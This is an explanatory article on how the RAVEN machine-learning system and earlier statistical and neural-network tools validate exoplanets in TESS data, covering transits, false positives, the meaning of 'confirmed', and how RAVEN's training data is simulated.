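# RAVEN and the 118 exoplanets validated in TESS data

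## How TESS finds planets and what counts as confirmed

RAVEN is an artificial-intelligence system that estimates how likely it is that small, repeated dips in a star's brightness come from an exoplanet, a planet orbiting a star other than the Sun. In March 2026, astronomers at the University of Warwick, in England, and their colleagues reported the results of running it on data from NASA's Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS) for 2.2 million stars. They counted 118 confirmed planets, 31 of them new, and about 2,000 candidates. Interpreting the figure of 118 requires knowing what else can make a star dim and what astronomers mean by "confirmed", which they use more loosely than a general reader might expect.

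### Transits

A planet whose orbit lies nearly edge-on to the Earth crosses the face of its star once per orbit and blocks a little of the light. Astronomers call the crossing a transit. On a light curve, the plot of a star's brightness against time, the line runs roughly level, drops for a few hours, recovers, and drops again one orbital period later. Because the planet is dark and covers part of a bright disc, the depth of the drop is close to the ratio of the two areas:

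depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

Jupiter has about a tenth of the Sun's radius, so a distant observer would see it dim the Sun by 1%. Neptune would dim it by about 1,250 parts per million and Earth by about 84. The star's size matters as much as the planet's. An Earth-sized planet would produce a dip four times as deep around a star with half the Sun's radius.

The formula gives only the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's, so a 10% error in the star's radius causes a 10% error in the planet's. The depth also can't be used to determine the object's mass. The smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter, and so are brown dwarfs, which are too heavy to be planets but too light to shine as stars do. A 1% dip in the light of a Sun-like star could therefore come from a Jupiter-sized planet, a brown dwarf, or a small star.

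Most planets never transit as seen from Earth. For a randomly tilted circular orbit, the chance of a transit is roughly the star's radius divided by the orbital distance. That is about 11% for a planet circling a Sun-like star every three days and under half a percent for one at the Earth's distance. Transit surveys therefore need many stars and find mostly close-in planets. Even to find hot Jupiters, giant planets that orbit in a few days and are the easiest kind to detect, astronomers must monitor thousands of stars for several weeks, according to *The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite* (Winn 2024), a review by an astronomer who joined the TESS team in 2006.

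### The satellite and its data

NASA launched TESS in April 2018. It carries four nearly identical cameras, each with an aperture of about 10 centimetres and, according to MIT's *TESS Spacecraft* page, a field of view 24 degrees on a side. Together they cover a strip of 24 by 96 degrees, about one eighteenth of the sky. TESS observes each strip, called a sector, for about 27 days before turning to the next. Thirteen sectors make up each half of the sky, and they overlap near the poles of the ecliptic (the plane of the Earth's orbit), so a star gets from 27 to 351 days of coverage in the year TESS spends on its half. In a single sector, a planet on a three-day orbit makes nine transits, while one on a forty-day orbit makes at most one and often none.

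The cameras read out every two seconds, producing far more data than the spacecraft can store or send home, so an onboard computer adds the exposures together. For several thousand chosen stars per sector, it keeps small cut-out images at intervals of two minutes or 20 seconds. It records everything else in full-frame images, which TESS produced every 30 minutes at first, later every 10 minutes and now every 200 seconds. A search through millions of stars depends mostly on these full-frame images, and the early ones have coarse time resolution. Before the launch, Sullivan and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite: Simulations of planet detections and astrophysical false positives* that 30-minute images make any transit shorter than an hour look longer and shallower than it was. This distortion makes it harder to tell what caused a dip, because its shape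 is one of the main clues.

To turn images into a light curve, software adds up the light in a patch of pixels around the star (the aperture), subtracts light from the background sky, and "detrends" the result by removing slow changes caused by the instrument or the star itself. Groups make different choices in these steps, so, as Winn notes, several versions of the same star's light curve exist. Search programs then test many combinations of period, timing and duration for a repeating dip that stands out from the noise.

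To set the detection threshold, Sullivan and colleagues searched for transits in 200,000 artificial light curves containing only random noise. About one spurious detection remained at a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.1, which they raised to 7.3 to allow for the filtering of cosmic-ray hits. They also required at least two transits. An Earth-sized planet on a three-day orbit around a twin of the Sun would transit nine times in a single sector, for about 2.6 hours each time, or about 23 hours in total. The TESS design allowed for a systematic error of 60 parts per million in one hour of data. In the forecast, this error is assumed to fall with the square root of the observing time, to about 12 parts per million over 23 hours. The planet's dip of 84 parts per million is just under 7 times that error, so the signal misses the threshold even before the random noise in the starlight is included. A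 Neptune-sized planet on the same orbit would exceed the threshold many times over.

Sullivan and colleagues warned that their detection threshold, which allows about one fluke among 200,000 stars, would let through more in searches of the full-frame images, which cover many more stars. This matters for a survey as large as RAVEN's. By simple proportion, 2.2 million stars would yield about eleven flukes, and the number could be higher because real noise is less predictable than simulated noise. Real, repeating dips not caused by planets are a bigger problem, and the same forecast expected at least several hundred detections of them.

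### What else makes a star dim

Astronomers call a transit-like signal that isn't caused by a planet a false positive. The simplest kind is an eclipsing binary, in which what looks like one star is two stars that orbit each other and pass in front of one another as seen from Earth. When two equal stars eclipse each other fully, their combined light drops by half, which is too much to be mistaken for a planet. But if one star only clips the edge of the other, the dip can be as shallow as a planet's. A very small star crossing a Sun-like one also blocks only about 1% of the light, as Jupiter would.

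Astronomers can usually recognize a binary by its two eclipses per orbit, one as each star passes behind the other, which normally differ in depth. However, *High five from ASTEP* (2025), a study of long-period TESS candidates with an Antarctic telescope, reports that two supposed planets, TOI-2404.02 and TOI-2404.03, turned out to be the two eclipses of one binary on an elongated orbit. If the two stars are nearly identical, the eclipses look the same and the search software reports half the true period.

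A second dip can come from a very hot planet as well as from a binary, because the planet gives off its own light and the total drops slightly when it goes behind its star. In *The TESS Triple-9 Catalog* (2022), a uniform check of 999 TESS candidates, the vetting team flagged 32 for a possible secondary eclipse. Their rules would also have rejected some planets that other astronomers had already confirmed, because the light curve alone did not show whether a star or a hot planet was passing out of sight.

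The eclipsing pair may also belong to a triple system, with a brighter third star whose light swamps theirs. The dip then shrinks in proportion:

observed depth = true depth × the eclipsing pair's share of the total light

If an eclipsing pair of stars is bound to a brighter star and supplies only 2% of the total light, then when the pair dims by half, the total drops by 1%, about as much as a Jupiter-sized planet would cause. Because the three stars are bound together, they appear close together on the sky, and a telescope may not separate them. Measuring the dip in different colours can help distinguish the pair from a planet. If the eclipsing stars are redder than the bright one, the dip is deeper in red light than in blue, whereas a dark planet crossing a single star blocks nearly the same fraction of the light at every colour.

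A background binary produces the same dilution by chance. The pair lies far behind the target but on almost the same line of sight. According to Winn, blends of a bright star with a faint eclipsing binary were common in the ground-based transit surveys of the 2000s and hard to tell from planets. High-resolution images can rule out a background star more than a fraction of an arcsecond from the target (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). At smaller separations, astronomers have to rely on how improbable the alignment is.

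Misleading signals in TESS data often come from neighbouring stars that are already catalogued. Each TESS pixel spans about 21 arcseconds, and the images are comparable in sharpness to human eyesight. *Vetting of 384 TESS Objects of Interest with TRICERATOPS* (Giacalone, Dressing and colleagues, 2020) puts the area of sky covered by each pixel at roughly 25 times that of a pixel on Kepler, NASA's earlier planet-hunting telescope. Light from a neighbouring star therefore leaks into the target's aperture, and if the neighbour is an eclipsing binary, its eclipses appear, much diluted, in the target's light curve. If the neighbour has a real planet, the survey assigns the planet to the wrong star and gets its size wrong.

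When light leaks in this way, the centre of the light shifts away from the dimming star during the dip. The Triple-9 team flagged 49 candidates for a possible shift. Another test is to enlarge the aperture. If the dip gets deeper, the signal is coming from a star near the edge, because the larger aperture takes in more of that star's light. *The occurrence rate of giant planets orbiting low-mass stars with TESS* (2023) describes this test with three apertures, ranging from a single pixel to five pixels by five. The test showed that one candidate was a nearby eclipsing binary.

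Astronomers who know about blending can still miss it. Zasche (2026), in *Large fraction of blends from Rowan et al. (2023)*, re-examined 225 objects that an earlier paper had listed as candidate systems containing two eclipsing binaries each. In 76 of them, a third of the total, the signals came from two unrelated binaries, typically dozens of arcseconds apart. Zasche blamed the large TESS pixels and a failure to check other catalogues. The study covered binary stars, so the one-third figure doesn't measure the error rate among planets, but the same blending affects both.

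Some dips come from the star alone. Stars pulsate, and dark spots move in and out of view as a star rotates, so the brightness changes with a regular period. These changes are usually smoother and slower than a transit. Detrending removes much of them, but what remains can match a small planet's transit in duration and depth. The problem is worst for young stars, which vary the most.

The remaining false signals come from the instrument. Light from the Earth or Moon scatters into the cameras, small pointing errors move a star across pixels of unequal sensitivity, and thruster firings can leave glitches in the data. *The TESS Ten Thousand Catalog* (2025) used a neural network to look for eclipsing binaries. In one sector, scattered light closely matched the shape of an eclipse, and the network accepted it. Only 14 to 44% of the network's eclipse-like light curves were expected to be real eclipsing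 binaries, so people had to check them afterwards.

### Candidate, validated, confirmed

A transit-like signal that passes the first checks becomes a candidate. The TESS team calls its own candidates TESS Objects of Interest and numbers them, as in TOI-2404. Sorting signals into likely planets and likely false positives is called vetting, and automated programs have done much of it since the Kepler mission. Passing vetting only makes a candidate worth a closer look. According to IPAC, the Caltech centre that hosts NASA's exoplanet archive, most candidates need follow-up observations, often on another telescope, and the waiting list is long because these observations take time.

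Strictly speaking, confirming a planet requires independent evidence, usually a measurement of its mass. An orbiting planet's gravity moves its star, and a spectrograph can measure the star's radial velocity, which is its speed towards or away from the Earth. This method distinguishes planets from stars very well. A planet of Jupiter's mass on a three-day orbit moves a Sun-like star at about 140 metres per second, and even the lightest star on that orbit would move it about 75 times as fast. But an Earth-mass planet on the same orbit would move it at less than half a metre per second. Measuring such small motions takes a bright, quiet star and a lot of time on a large telescope.

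Validation arose because most of Kepler's stars were too faint for mass measurements. As Winn recounts, astronomers came to accept a planet as "validated" if the data passed a series of statistical tests against false positives. Giacalone and colleagues define validation as ruling out the astrophysical alternatives with enough certainty to give a candidate a status similar to that of a planet with a measured mass. Astronomers calculate the probability that the signal is a false positive and accept the planet if that probability is below a set limit, commonly 1%. TRICERATOPS, the tool Giacalone and colleagues built, uses 1.5%, with a separate limit of 0.1% for signals from known nearby stars.

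Few candidates are validated. When the team ran TRICERATOPS on 384 unclassified TESS candidates, it validated 12, classified another 125 as likely planets, and classified 52 as likely false positives from nearby stars.

A validated planet is a candidate for which every alternative that was considered is very improbable. TRICERATOPS compares the planet explanation with various arrangements of stars, but *Validation of Ariel candidates orbiting K-M stars* (2026) notes that it doesn't account for instrument effects or variability in the star. A glitch that looks like a transit could therefore get a low false-positive probability, so earlier vetting has to catch it. Validation also leaves the planet's mass unknown, and without the mass we can't calculate its density or use that to learn about its composition. The missing mass hardly matters for counting planets, provided the probabilities are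 right.

### Why "confirmed" may mean "validated"

Most published totals of known planets come from the NASA Exoplanet Archive. The archive lists every planet that meets its criteria as confirmed and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, has no separate category for validated planets. Its *Exoplanet Criteria for Inclusion in the Archive* require a mass, or minimum mass, of no more than 30 times Jupiter's and exclude free-floating objects. There must also be enough follow-up and validation to make a false positive "unlikely", which the criteria do not define numerically, and the results must have passed peer review and been accepted for publication.

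One of the archive's tables offers a rough way to tell validated planets from other confirmed planets. The table estimates a mass for any planet that has a known radius but no measured mass, so an entry with a calculated mass is typically a validated planet. News reports seldom explain this distinction. A report that astronomers have "confirmed" 118 planets with an AI system is correct by the archive's usage, but it need not mean that anyone has measured the planets' masses. RAVEN's 118 planets were validated using calculated probabilities.

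If a later peer-reviewed paper shows that something else caused a confirmed planet's signal, the archive relabels the object a "false positive planet" and drops it from the main tables. Christiansen, McElroy and colleagues (2025), in *The NASA Exoplanet Archive and Exoplanet Follow-up Observing Program*, give the example of Alpha Centauri B b, once celebrated as a planet in the nearest star system to the Sun. If a new analysis fails to find a confirmed planet in the same data, or finds it with substantially different properties, the entry stays confirmed but gets a "controversial" flag until someone settles the matter.

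On 11 September 2026, the NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 8,148 TESS project candidates and 936 confirmed TESS planets, out of 6,366 confirmed planets from all sources. In October, a weekly batch of 70 new planets took the TESS count past 1,000, as IPAC's *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!* announced, and by mid-month the count was 1,008. RAVEN's 118 planets would make up about 12% of that total, and its 31 new planets about 3%.

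The candidate count is much less definite because it covers only the TESS project's own list. Other teams search the same data with their own software and keep their own lists. According to EarthSky, a single machine-learning search by a Princeton-led team added more than 10,000 candidates in April 2026, more than the project's whole list.

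## Calculating the probability that a signal is a planet

Astronomers turned to validation because most of Kepler's stars were too faint for mass measurements. The telescope monitored about 200,000 stars between 2009 and 2013 and found thousands of candidate planets. *False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest* (Morton, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reports that radial velocities gave masses for only a few of them. Astronomers confirmed rather more from transit timing variations, the shifts in transit times that occur when planets in one system pull on each other, but they could not use either method for the vast majority of candidates.

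An early validation program, BLENDER, simulated the possible false positives for a candidate in physical detail. Giacalone and colleagues call it robust but too slow and labour-intensive for large numbers of candidates. PASTIS, also rigorous, wasn't built for bulk use either. Timothy Morton designed a third program, vespa, to run on a whole catalogue without supervision.

### The formula

For each possible explanation of a dip, vespa needs two numbers. The prior measures how common such an arrangement of stars or planets is, before anyone considers the shape of the dip. The likelihood measures how well the observed shape matches the dips that this arrangement would produce. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of explanation *i*:

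probability of *i* = (prior of *i* × likelihood of *i*) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all explanations)

The false-positive probability is the combined probability of every explanation other than a planet. The example below uses invented numbers and only three explanations. The likelihoods are probability densities, so they can be greater than 1, and only their ratios matter.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability |
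|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 99.26% |
| Eclipsing binary | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.25% |
| Background binary | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.50% |

The false-positive probability is 0.00015 / 0.02015, or 0.74%, which is below a 1% limit. The eclipsing binary is half as common as the planet, but it rarely produces dips of the right shape. Although the background binary is 50 times rarer than the planet, it adds twice as much to the false-positive probability as the eclipsing binary does, because its dips match the shape better.

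Tripling the prior for the background binary, to 0.0006, raises the false-positive probability to 1.7%, so the candidate fails validation even though its light curve is unchanged. An error of that size is easy to make because the prior is proportional to the area of sky in which an unseen binary could lie, and widening the radius of that area from 0.5 to 0.87 arcseconds triples it. A sharper image of the star can shrink the area enough to validate a candidate without any new transit data.

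The formula also makes the probabilities of the listed explanations add up to 100%. If the true cause isn't on the list, an explanation that fits the data poorly can still get a probability of 99% because the others fit even worse.

### What vespa did with the Kepler catalogue

For each signal, vespa goes through five steps:

1. It fits a trapezoid to the dip, with three parameters: the depth, the duration, and how steep the sides are. A planet usually gives a flat-bottomed dip, whereas a grazing pair of stars gives a V. The program keeps the whole range of trapezoids that fit the data, not just the best one.
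2. It simulates a population of systems for each explanation, using what astronomers know about the target star. The explanations are a planet, an eclipsing binary, a triple system containing an eclipsing pair, and a background binary. The stellar cases each have a second version for pairs whose two eclipses look alike.
3. It fits a trapezoid to every simulated dip.
4. It calculates the priors and likelihoods. Simulated systems that contradict the observations don't count, such as binaries with a second eclipse deep enough for Kepler to have seen. The likelihood is high if the remaining dips cluster around the observed shape.
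5. It puts the numbers into the formula.

In case their list of explanations was incomplete, Morton and colleagues added two artificial ones: "boxy", for dips with sides too steep for a typical planet, and "long", for dips that last too long. Each has a prior of 0.00005, or about ten such dips among Kepler's 200,000 stars. This fix is crude but works to some extent, since "long" was the favoured explanation for 526 signals that the Kepler project had already rejected.

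The calculation took about half an hour per signal on one processor core, or roughly a day for the whole catalogue on 200 cores. It succeeded for 7,056 signals. Because vespa can't recognize signals caused by instrument faults or a varying star, Morton and colleagues fully trusted its results only for signals that had passed Kepler's other vetting, were well above the noise, and had a probability above 99% of coming from the target star. Of the 2,857 signals that met these criteria, 1,935 had a false-positive probability below 1%. Of those, 1,284 had not previously been validated or confirmed as planets, and adding them more than doubled Kepler's total. Another 428 candidates had a probability above 90% of being false positives.

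If the probabilities are right, fewer than 13 of the 1,284 new planets should be false. The paper describes the 1% limit as arbitrary. Near the limit, randomness in the simulations alone typically makes the calculated probability uncertain by about 12% of its value, so a candidate at 0.95% might exceed the limit on a second run.

The average false-positive probability was about 7% for candidates smaller than four Earth radii and 84% for those larger than 15, many of which are stars. A separate campaign had measured radial velocities for 129 giant-planet candidates, which allowed a check on the method. Vespa gave the planets that campaign confirmed an average false-positive probability of 10%, compared with 75% for the eclipsing binaries. This is good evidence that vespa can distinguish large planets from eclipsing binaries, but weaker evidence of how well it works on small planets, which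 make up most of the validated ones and which the campaign did not cover.

A planet validated with vespa may be larger than its listed size, sometimes much larger, because Morton and colleagues did not count a planet orbiting an unseen companion of the target star as a false positive. The priors are also partly circular, as Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2021) object in *ExoMiner*. Vespa uses an estimate of how common planets are to decide which signals are planets, but astronomers must first know which signals are planets to make that estimate.

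Astronomers working on TESS have largely stopped using vespa. *Identification of the Top TESS Objects of Interest for Atmospheric Characterization* (2023) ran both vespa and TRICERATOPS but gave more weight to TRICERATOPS because nobody was maintaining vespa. TRICERATOPS uses the same kind of formula but adds the known stars within 2.5 arcminutes of the target, which matters greatly because TESS has large pixels. According to *VaTEST II* (2023), vespa can't be used if a known star lies within its search radius. Giacalone and colleagues set the TRICERATOPS limits by running it on 68 TESS candidates that other astronomers had confirmed or rejected. An upgraded version appeared in *Validation of TESS Planet Candidates with Multi-Color Transit Photometry and TRICERATOPS+* (2025), which combined TESS data with ground-based transits in several colours and validated six planets.

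### Several signals around one star

A planet can also be validated largely because its star shows more than one signal, with little analysis of the individual dip. Suppose a survey covers 100,000 stars. False positives occur around 1,000 of them, at random, and another 1,000 have transiting planets. By chance, about ten stars will show both a planet and a false positive, and about five will show two false positives. But planets in the same system often orbit in nearly the same plane, so if one transits, its neighbours are likely to transit too. If 300 of the stars with transiting planets show two, then the stars with more than one signal have about 630 signals between them. About 20 of those, or 3%, are false, compared with more than half of the signals from stars that show only one.

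Jack Lissauer and colleagues developed this argument for Kepler in 2012, and it led to the validation of more than 800 planets. It assumes that false positives are distributed randomly among stars and that stars with planets are no more likely to have them than other stars. *Multiplicity Boost Of Transit Signal Classifiers* (Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on Kepler's final catalogue. The model predicted about 96 identified false positives among stars with several signals, but the catalogue had 72. A shortfall that large would occur by chance only 0.6% of the time, so the model doesn't fit well. Taken at face value, though, the error makes the argument more cautious, because it allows for more false positives than were found.

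The catalogue's counts show how much a star's other signals matter:

| Other signals from the same star | Confirmed planets | Certified false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,315 | 3,406 |
| One false positive | 6 | 90 |
| One planet | 510 | 6 |
| Two planets | 294 | 4 |
| Three planets | 136 | 0 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the planets in the lower rows were classified as planets using the same argument that the table seems to support. Results from vespa are better evidence, because its calculations did not use the number of signals a star had. It still gave candidates in multiple systems an average false-positive probability of 8%, compared with 21% for single candidates.

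The argument can also be wrong about a particular signal. The star KOI-82 has five confirmed planets and one certified false positive. Anyone who accepted every further signal from a star with five planets would have accepted the false positive.

### A neural network that ranks signals

A neural network can recognize planets without physical simulation. It is a program that adjusts a large set of internal weights until its outputs match examples that people have labelled. Shallue and Vanderburg (2017) trained one for *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning*, using 15,737 labelled Kepler signals: 3,600 planet candidates, 9,596 astrophysical false positives, and 2,541 signals that weren't transits. They kept a tenth of the signals for testing and another tenth for choosing the network's settings.

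The network receives two versions of each light curve, both folded so that the transits overlap. One covers the whole orbit and can reveal a second eclipse. The other is a close-up of the transit, which shows whether the dip is U-shaped or V-shaped. Small filters slide along each curve and detect features such as steep edges. Later layers combine the filters' outputs into a score between 0 and 1.

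The widely quoted result of 98.8% is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen planet candidate a higher score than a randomly chosen false positive, not the share of accepted signals that are planets. At one setting, the network found 95% of the planets in the test set, and 90% of the signals it accepted were planets. That is useful for deciding which signals to examine next but far short of the standard for validation. When Shallue and Vanderburg applied the network to new signals from stars with known planets, they used it to pick out the best ones and then examined those further. They validated two planets, Kepler-80 g and Kepler-90 i. Kepler-90 i is the eighth known planet of its star.

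In tests on simulated signals, the network accepted 81% of planets, but also 65% of eclipsing binaries and 90% of signals from a neighbouring star. The last figure is unsurprising, because the network had no information about where in the image the light was changing, and no classifier can work that out from a light curve alone.

### From a score to a probability

A network's scores must be calibrated before they can be treated as probabilities, so that about 99% of the signals with a score near 0.99 are planets. Good ranking doesn't guarantee this, because halving every score would leave both the ranking and the 98.8% figure unchanged.

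Even a well-calibrated score is accurate only for the mix of signals it was calibrated on. About 23% of Shallue and Vanderburg's examples were planet candidates. Their network found 95% of these, and one in ten of the signals it accepted was a false positive, which implies that it accepted about 3% of all the false positives. At the same rates, if only 100 of 10,000 signals were planets, the network would accept 95 planets and about 310 false positives, so fewer than a quarter of the signals it accepted would be planets.

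Three researchers at the University of Warwick took up both problems. Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas (2020), in *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning*, trained four types of classifier on Kepler signals, using 38 measurements of each signal and its star together with the shape of the transit. They then put the score into a formula much like vespa's:

probability of a planet = (planet score × planet prior) / (planet score × planet prior + false-positive score × false-positive prior)

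The planet prior was 0.0308, the chance that a random Kepler target has a transiting planet that Kepler could detect. The eclipsing-binary prior was 0.0048, because only about 5.5% of Sun-like stars have a companion star with an orbit shorter than 320 days, and most of those pairs never eclipse. If a signal certainly comes from the target star, the false-positive priors add up to about 0.0155, roughly half the planet prior. A score of 98.5% then becomes a probability of 99.2%, which is enough for validation. More than half of that false-positive prior comes from planets orbiting a fainter companion star. Morton and colleagues would have counted these as planets, so the two methods calculate the probability of slightly different things.

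Calibrating the classifiers was harder because measuring the share of planets among top-scoring signals to within 1% required at least 10,000 test planets, and the team had only 2,274 real ones. They blended the measurements of similar planets to create 10,000 artificial examples, and did the same for false positives. One of the four classifiers, a Gaussian process classifier, produces probabilities directly and didn't need calibration. The extra examples reduce the counting error but can't correct any bias in the original labels. About half of the known Kepler planets had been validated with vespa, so the new method was trained partly on vespa's results.

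Armstrong and colleagues therefore required a planet probability above 99% from all four classifiers, a strong signal that was not unusual, and no sign of a companion star. Eighty-three unconfirmed candidates passed. The team then ran vespa on all 83 with updated data, and only 50 had a false-positive probability below its 1% limit. Some of the other 33 missed narrowly, such as KOI-704.01 at 1.2%, but KOI-92.01 was at 19%. The team validated the 50 on which both methods agreed.

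Across a much larger set of Kepler signals, the Gaussian process classifier and vespa agreed on whether a signal was more likely a planet or a false positive in 73% of cases. Many of the largest disagreements involved signals that Kepler's vetting had rejected, for which Morton and colleagues had warned against relying on vespa. Even so, two methods should rarely contradict each other when both give results with 99% certainty. Armstrong and colleagues advised against validating planets with any single fast method, including their own.

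### ExoMiner and the move to TESS

ExoMiner, a neural network from a team led by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses information that the 2017 network lacked. It is designed to follow the way an expert reads a vetting report. Separate branches handle the brightness over the whole orbit, the close-up of the transit, the movement of the centre of light, the difference between odd- and even-numbered transits, and any second eclipse. The network also receives measurements of the star and the candidate. The team could blank out one branch at a time to see which test had most affected a score. For false positives, the most influential test suggested a type of false positive, which matched the type in the catalogue in 79% of cases.

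When set so that 99% of the signals it accepted were planets, ExoMiner found 93.6% of the planets in the test data, compared with 76.3% for the best earlier classifier. Valizadegan and colleagues used it to validate 301 Kepler planets. Its scores were well calibrated without any adjustment. About 99.7% of the signals that scored above 0.99 were labelled as planets.

That calibration also depends on the data. When the team kept only planets confirmed by radial velocity, about a seventh of the original number, the share of accepted signals that were planets fell from about 97% to 80% at the usual threshold of 0.5. ExoMiner recognized planets just as well as before, but they made up a smaller share of the data.

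In another experiment, the team deliberately swapped the labels of some planets and astrophysical false positives in the training data. When 4% of the labels were wrong, almost no signals scored above 0.99. The team took this as reassurance that a network trained on bad labels would give less confident scores. The result is reassuring about random mistakes, but the experiment didn't test consistent ones. If one type of binary were always labelled as a planet, for example, the network would have a clear but false pattern to learn.

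In their 2023 paper, Valizadegan and colleagues added the several-signals argument to an improved ExoMiner and validated 69 more Kepler planets. They used a simple statistical model to combine the network's score with the numbers of planets, false positives and unclassified signals around the same star. Each additional known planet multiplied the odds that a new signal was a planet by nearly eight. With four known planets and no false positives, the model favoured a planet almost regardless of the dip, so they added safeguards against signals from background stars.

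Newer programs have replaced these Kepler versions for TESS. *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler* (Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues, 2025) applied what the network had learned from Kepler data to TESS's two-minute data, and *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (2026) extended the method to the full-frame images. *LEO-Vetter* (Kunimoto, Bryson and colleagues, 2025) automated the tests on the light curves and pixels so that the results could be used to count planets.

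The Warwick researchers had also planned to extend their work to TESS. A young mission has too few confirmed planets to train a classifier the way they had for Kepler, so they proposed simulating large numbers of planets and false positives. The simulations would also let them test a classifier on one type of false positive at a time.

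## How RAVEN is built and trained

The Warwick group then built the TESS system it had proposed and named it RAVEN, for "RAnking and Validation of ExoplaNets". *RAVEN* (Hadjigeorghiou, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Six of the paper's eight authors work at Warwick and two in Argentina, including Rodrigo Díaz, lead author of the 2014 paper on PASTIS. RAVEN uses a modified version of PASTIS to produce its simulations.

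RAVEN is a specialised classifier that takes a few dozen measurements of a dip and its star and returns a set of probabilities, typically in about a minute. The team has released the code and an online version, so other astronomers can run it on their own candidates.

A Neptune-sized planet that orbits a twin of the Sun every three days would transit nine times in one sector of TESS observations. Each transit would last about 2.6 hours and dim the star by about 1,250 parts per million.

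### Finding the dip

RAVEN uses light curves that a NASA-led processing centre makes from the full-frame images for up to 160,000 stars per sector. A filter detrends them by fitting a smooth curve to the data in a moving four-day window and removing that curve, which leaves dips of a few hours intact.

RAVEN then runs a box least-squares search. For each trial period between 0.5 and 16 days, it cuts the light curve into pieces of that length, stacks them, and looks for a box-shaped drop. With a trial period of three days, all nine transits line up and the search shows a strong peak. Weaker peaks appear at 1.5 and six days, where some of the transits still coincide. RAVEN keeps up to five peaks per star and skips any at half or double the period of a peak it has already kept.

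The search keeps a peak only if it rises above the background by at least seven times the typical fluctuation. The team chose this limit because the search recovered far fewer simulated planets below it. A second, looser threshold removes dips that are still weak after the transits are stacked.

### Simulating planets and their imitators

To train the classifiers, the team needed many examples of planets and of the things that look like them. They started with 1,200,520 stars that TESS had observed and that appeared to be single. Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping satellite, provides a score called RUWE, which measures how well the motion of a single star explains the measured positions. A score near 1 means a good fit, and a higher one suggests an unseen companion. The team excluded stars that scored above 1.05 and stars with known planet candidates.

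For each simulated planet, the software picks one of these stars, draws a radius between 1 and 16 Earth radii and a period between 0.5 and 16 days, and tilts the orbit at random. The radii and periods follow occurrence rates estimated from Kepler data. The software then calculates the light curve and rejects the planet if it never transits or if the dip is shallower than 300 parts per million. Of 4,645,720 simulated planets, 115,511 produced a usable dip.

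The team inserted each usable dip into the real TESS light curve of its star, so that the simulated transits had real noise, gaps and sector patterns. They then ran the box search, because RAVEN would only receive signals that such a search had found. The search recovered 44,907 of the planets. The team dropped 1,424 of these because the search had found only half or double the true period, which left 43,483 planets, compared with 2,274 for the Kepler method.

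False positives went through the same steps:

| Type | What causes the dip | Simulated systems with a usable dip | Share of usable dips that the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | A planet crossing the target star | 2.5% | 39% |
| Eclipsing binary | A second star crossing the target star | 19.8% | 96% |
| Bound eclipsing pair | Two eclipsing stars in a wide orbit around the target | 11.1% | 89% |
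| Companion's planet | A planet crossing an unseen companion of the target | 0.47% | 46% |
| Background binary | An unseen eclipsing pair far behind the target | 9.7% | 70% |
| Background planet | A planet crossing an unseen star far behind the target | 0.05% | 26% |
| Neighbouring binary | An eclipsing binary at a catalogued nearby position | 15.1% | 77% |
| Neighbouring triple | An eclipsing pair in a neighbouring triple system | 5.2% | 56% |
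| Neighbour's planet | A planet crossing a catalogued neighbour | 0.14% | 39% |

Background planets produced only 405 usable dips in 865,110 attempts, so the team dropped them, leaving seven simulated types of false positive. RAVEN counts a planet orbiting the target's companion star as a false positive, as the 2020 Kepler method did, although vespa did not. If the target star has a companion, a planet orbiting the target itself still counts as a planet.

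Simulating the three neighbouring types pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing time. Instead, the team took dips they had already simulated and scaled them down:

depth seen on target = depth on neighbour × (neighbour's share of the light / target's share of the light)

If the target supplies 90% of the light in the aperture and a neighbour 3.5%, then a 3.2% eclipse on the neighbour looks like a dip of about 1,250 parts per million on the target, the same as the Neptune-sized planet's. The target's share comes from the real observations and changes slightly from sector to sector as the aperture changes. A neighbour's eclipse can therefore vary in depth between sectors, and in extreme cases nearly vanish in some. The simulated examples include this effect, which can help distinguish neighbours' eclipses from planets.

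### Adding real noise

A simulation includes only the problems its designers anticipated, so the team added an eighth class made from real signals to cover starspots, pulsations, scattered light and other disturbances. They ran the box search on 100,000 TESS stars without inserting any simulated signals and found 218,073 peaks that passed both thresholds. Almost none of the signals from such a search are planets, so a random selection can represent noise and variability.

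The team excluded known candidates, very strong signals (which were consistently eclipses) and dips shallower than 300 parts per million. They then took one random peak from each of the remaining 65,907 stars. Some eclipsing binaries stayed in the sample, so the class is not pure noise.

### What simulation gains and risks

The labels on simulated examples are certain to be correct. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that their Kepler method's reliance on past classifications was a weakness, and that simulations could address it. Simulations also provide examples of types of false positive that astronomers have rarely or never confirmed in TESS data.

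The simulated signals used to train RAVEN may differ from real ones. A wrong assumption about binary stars, for example, would affect every simulated binary in the same way. Adding more simulated examples wouldn't correct the error, and testing on simulated signals held back from training wouldn't reveal it, because they share the assumption.

One known difference is that the simulated eclipsing binaries had a median dip of 95,000 parts per million, compared with about 7,000 for the TESS candidates that astronomers had identified as eclipsing binaries. This is mainly because NASA's vetting removes obvious, deep eclipses before a signal joins the official candidate list, whereas the team designed RAVEN for the unfiltered output of a search. A system trained for one of these populations is not ideal for the other.

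The choice of simulated planets also affects RAVEN's scores. The Neptunian desert is a range of very short orbits in which astronomers find few Neptune-sized planets. Because the simulated planets follow Kepler's occurrence rates, few of them lie in the desert, and Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues expect the classifiers to give lower scores to signals there (*Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN*, 2026). They argue that a desert planet that still passes must have other convincing features. The lower scores are a reasonable guard against false planets, but they also mean that RAVEN may miss real ones in a region that astronomers particularly want to study. To check how much the use of Kepler's rates matters, Cui, Armstrong and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers on planets spread evenly over the logarithms of radius and period (*Demographics of Close-In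 TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars*, 2026).

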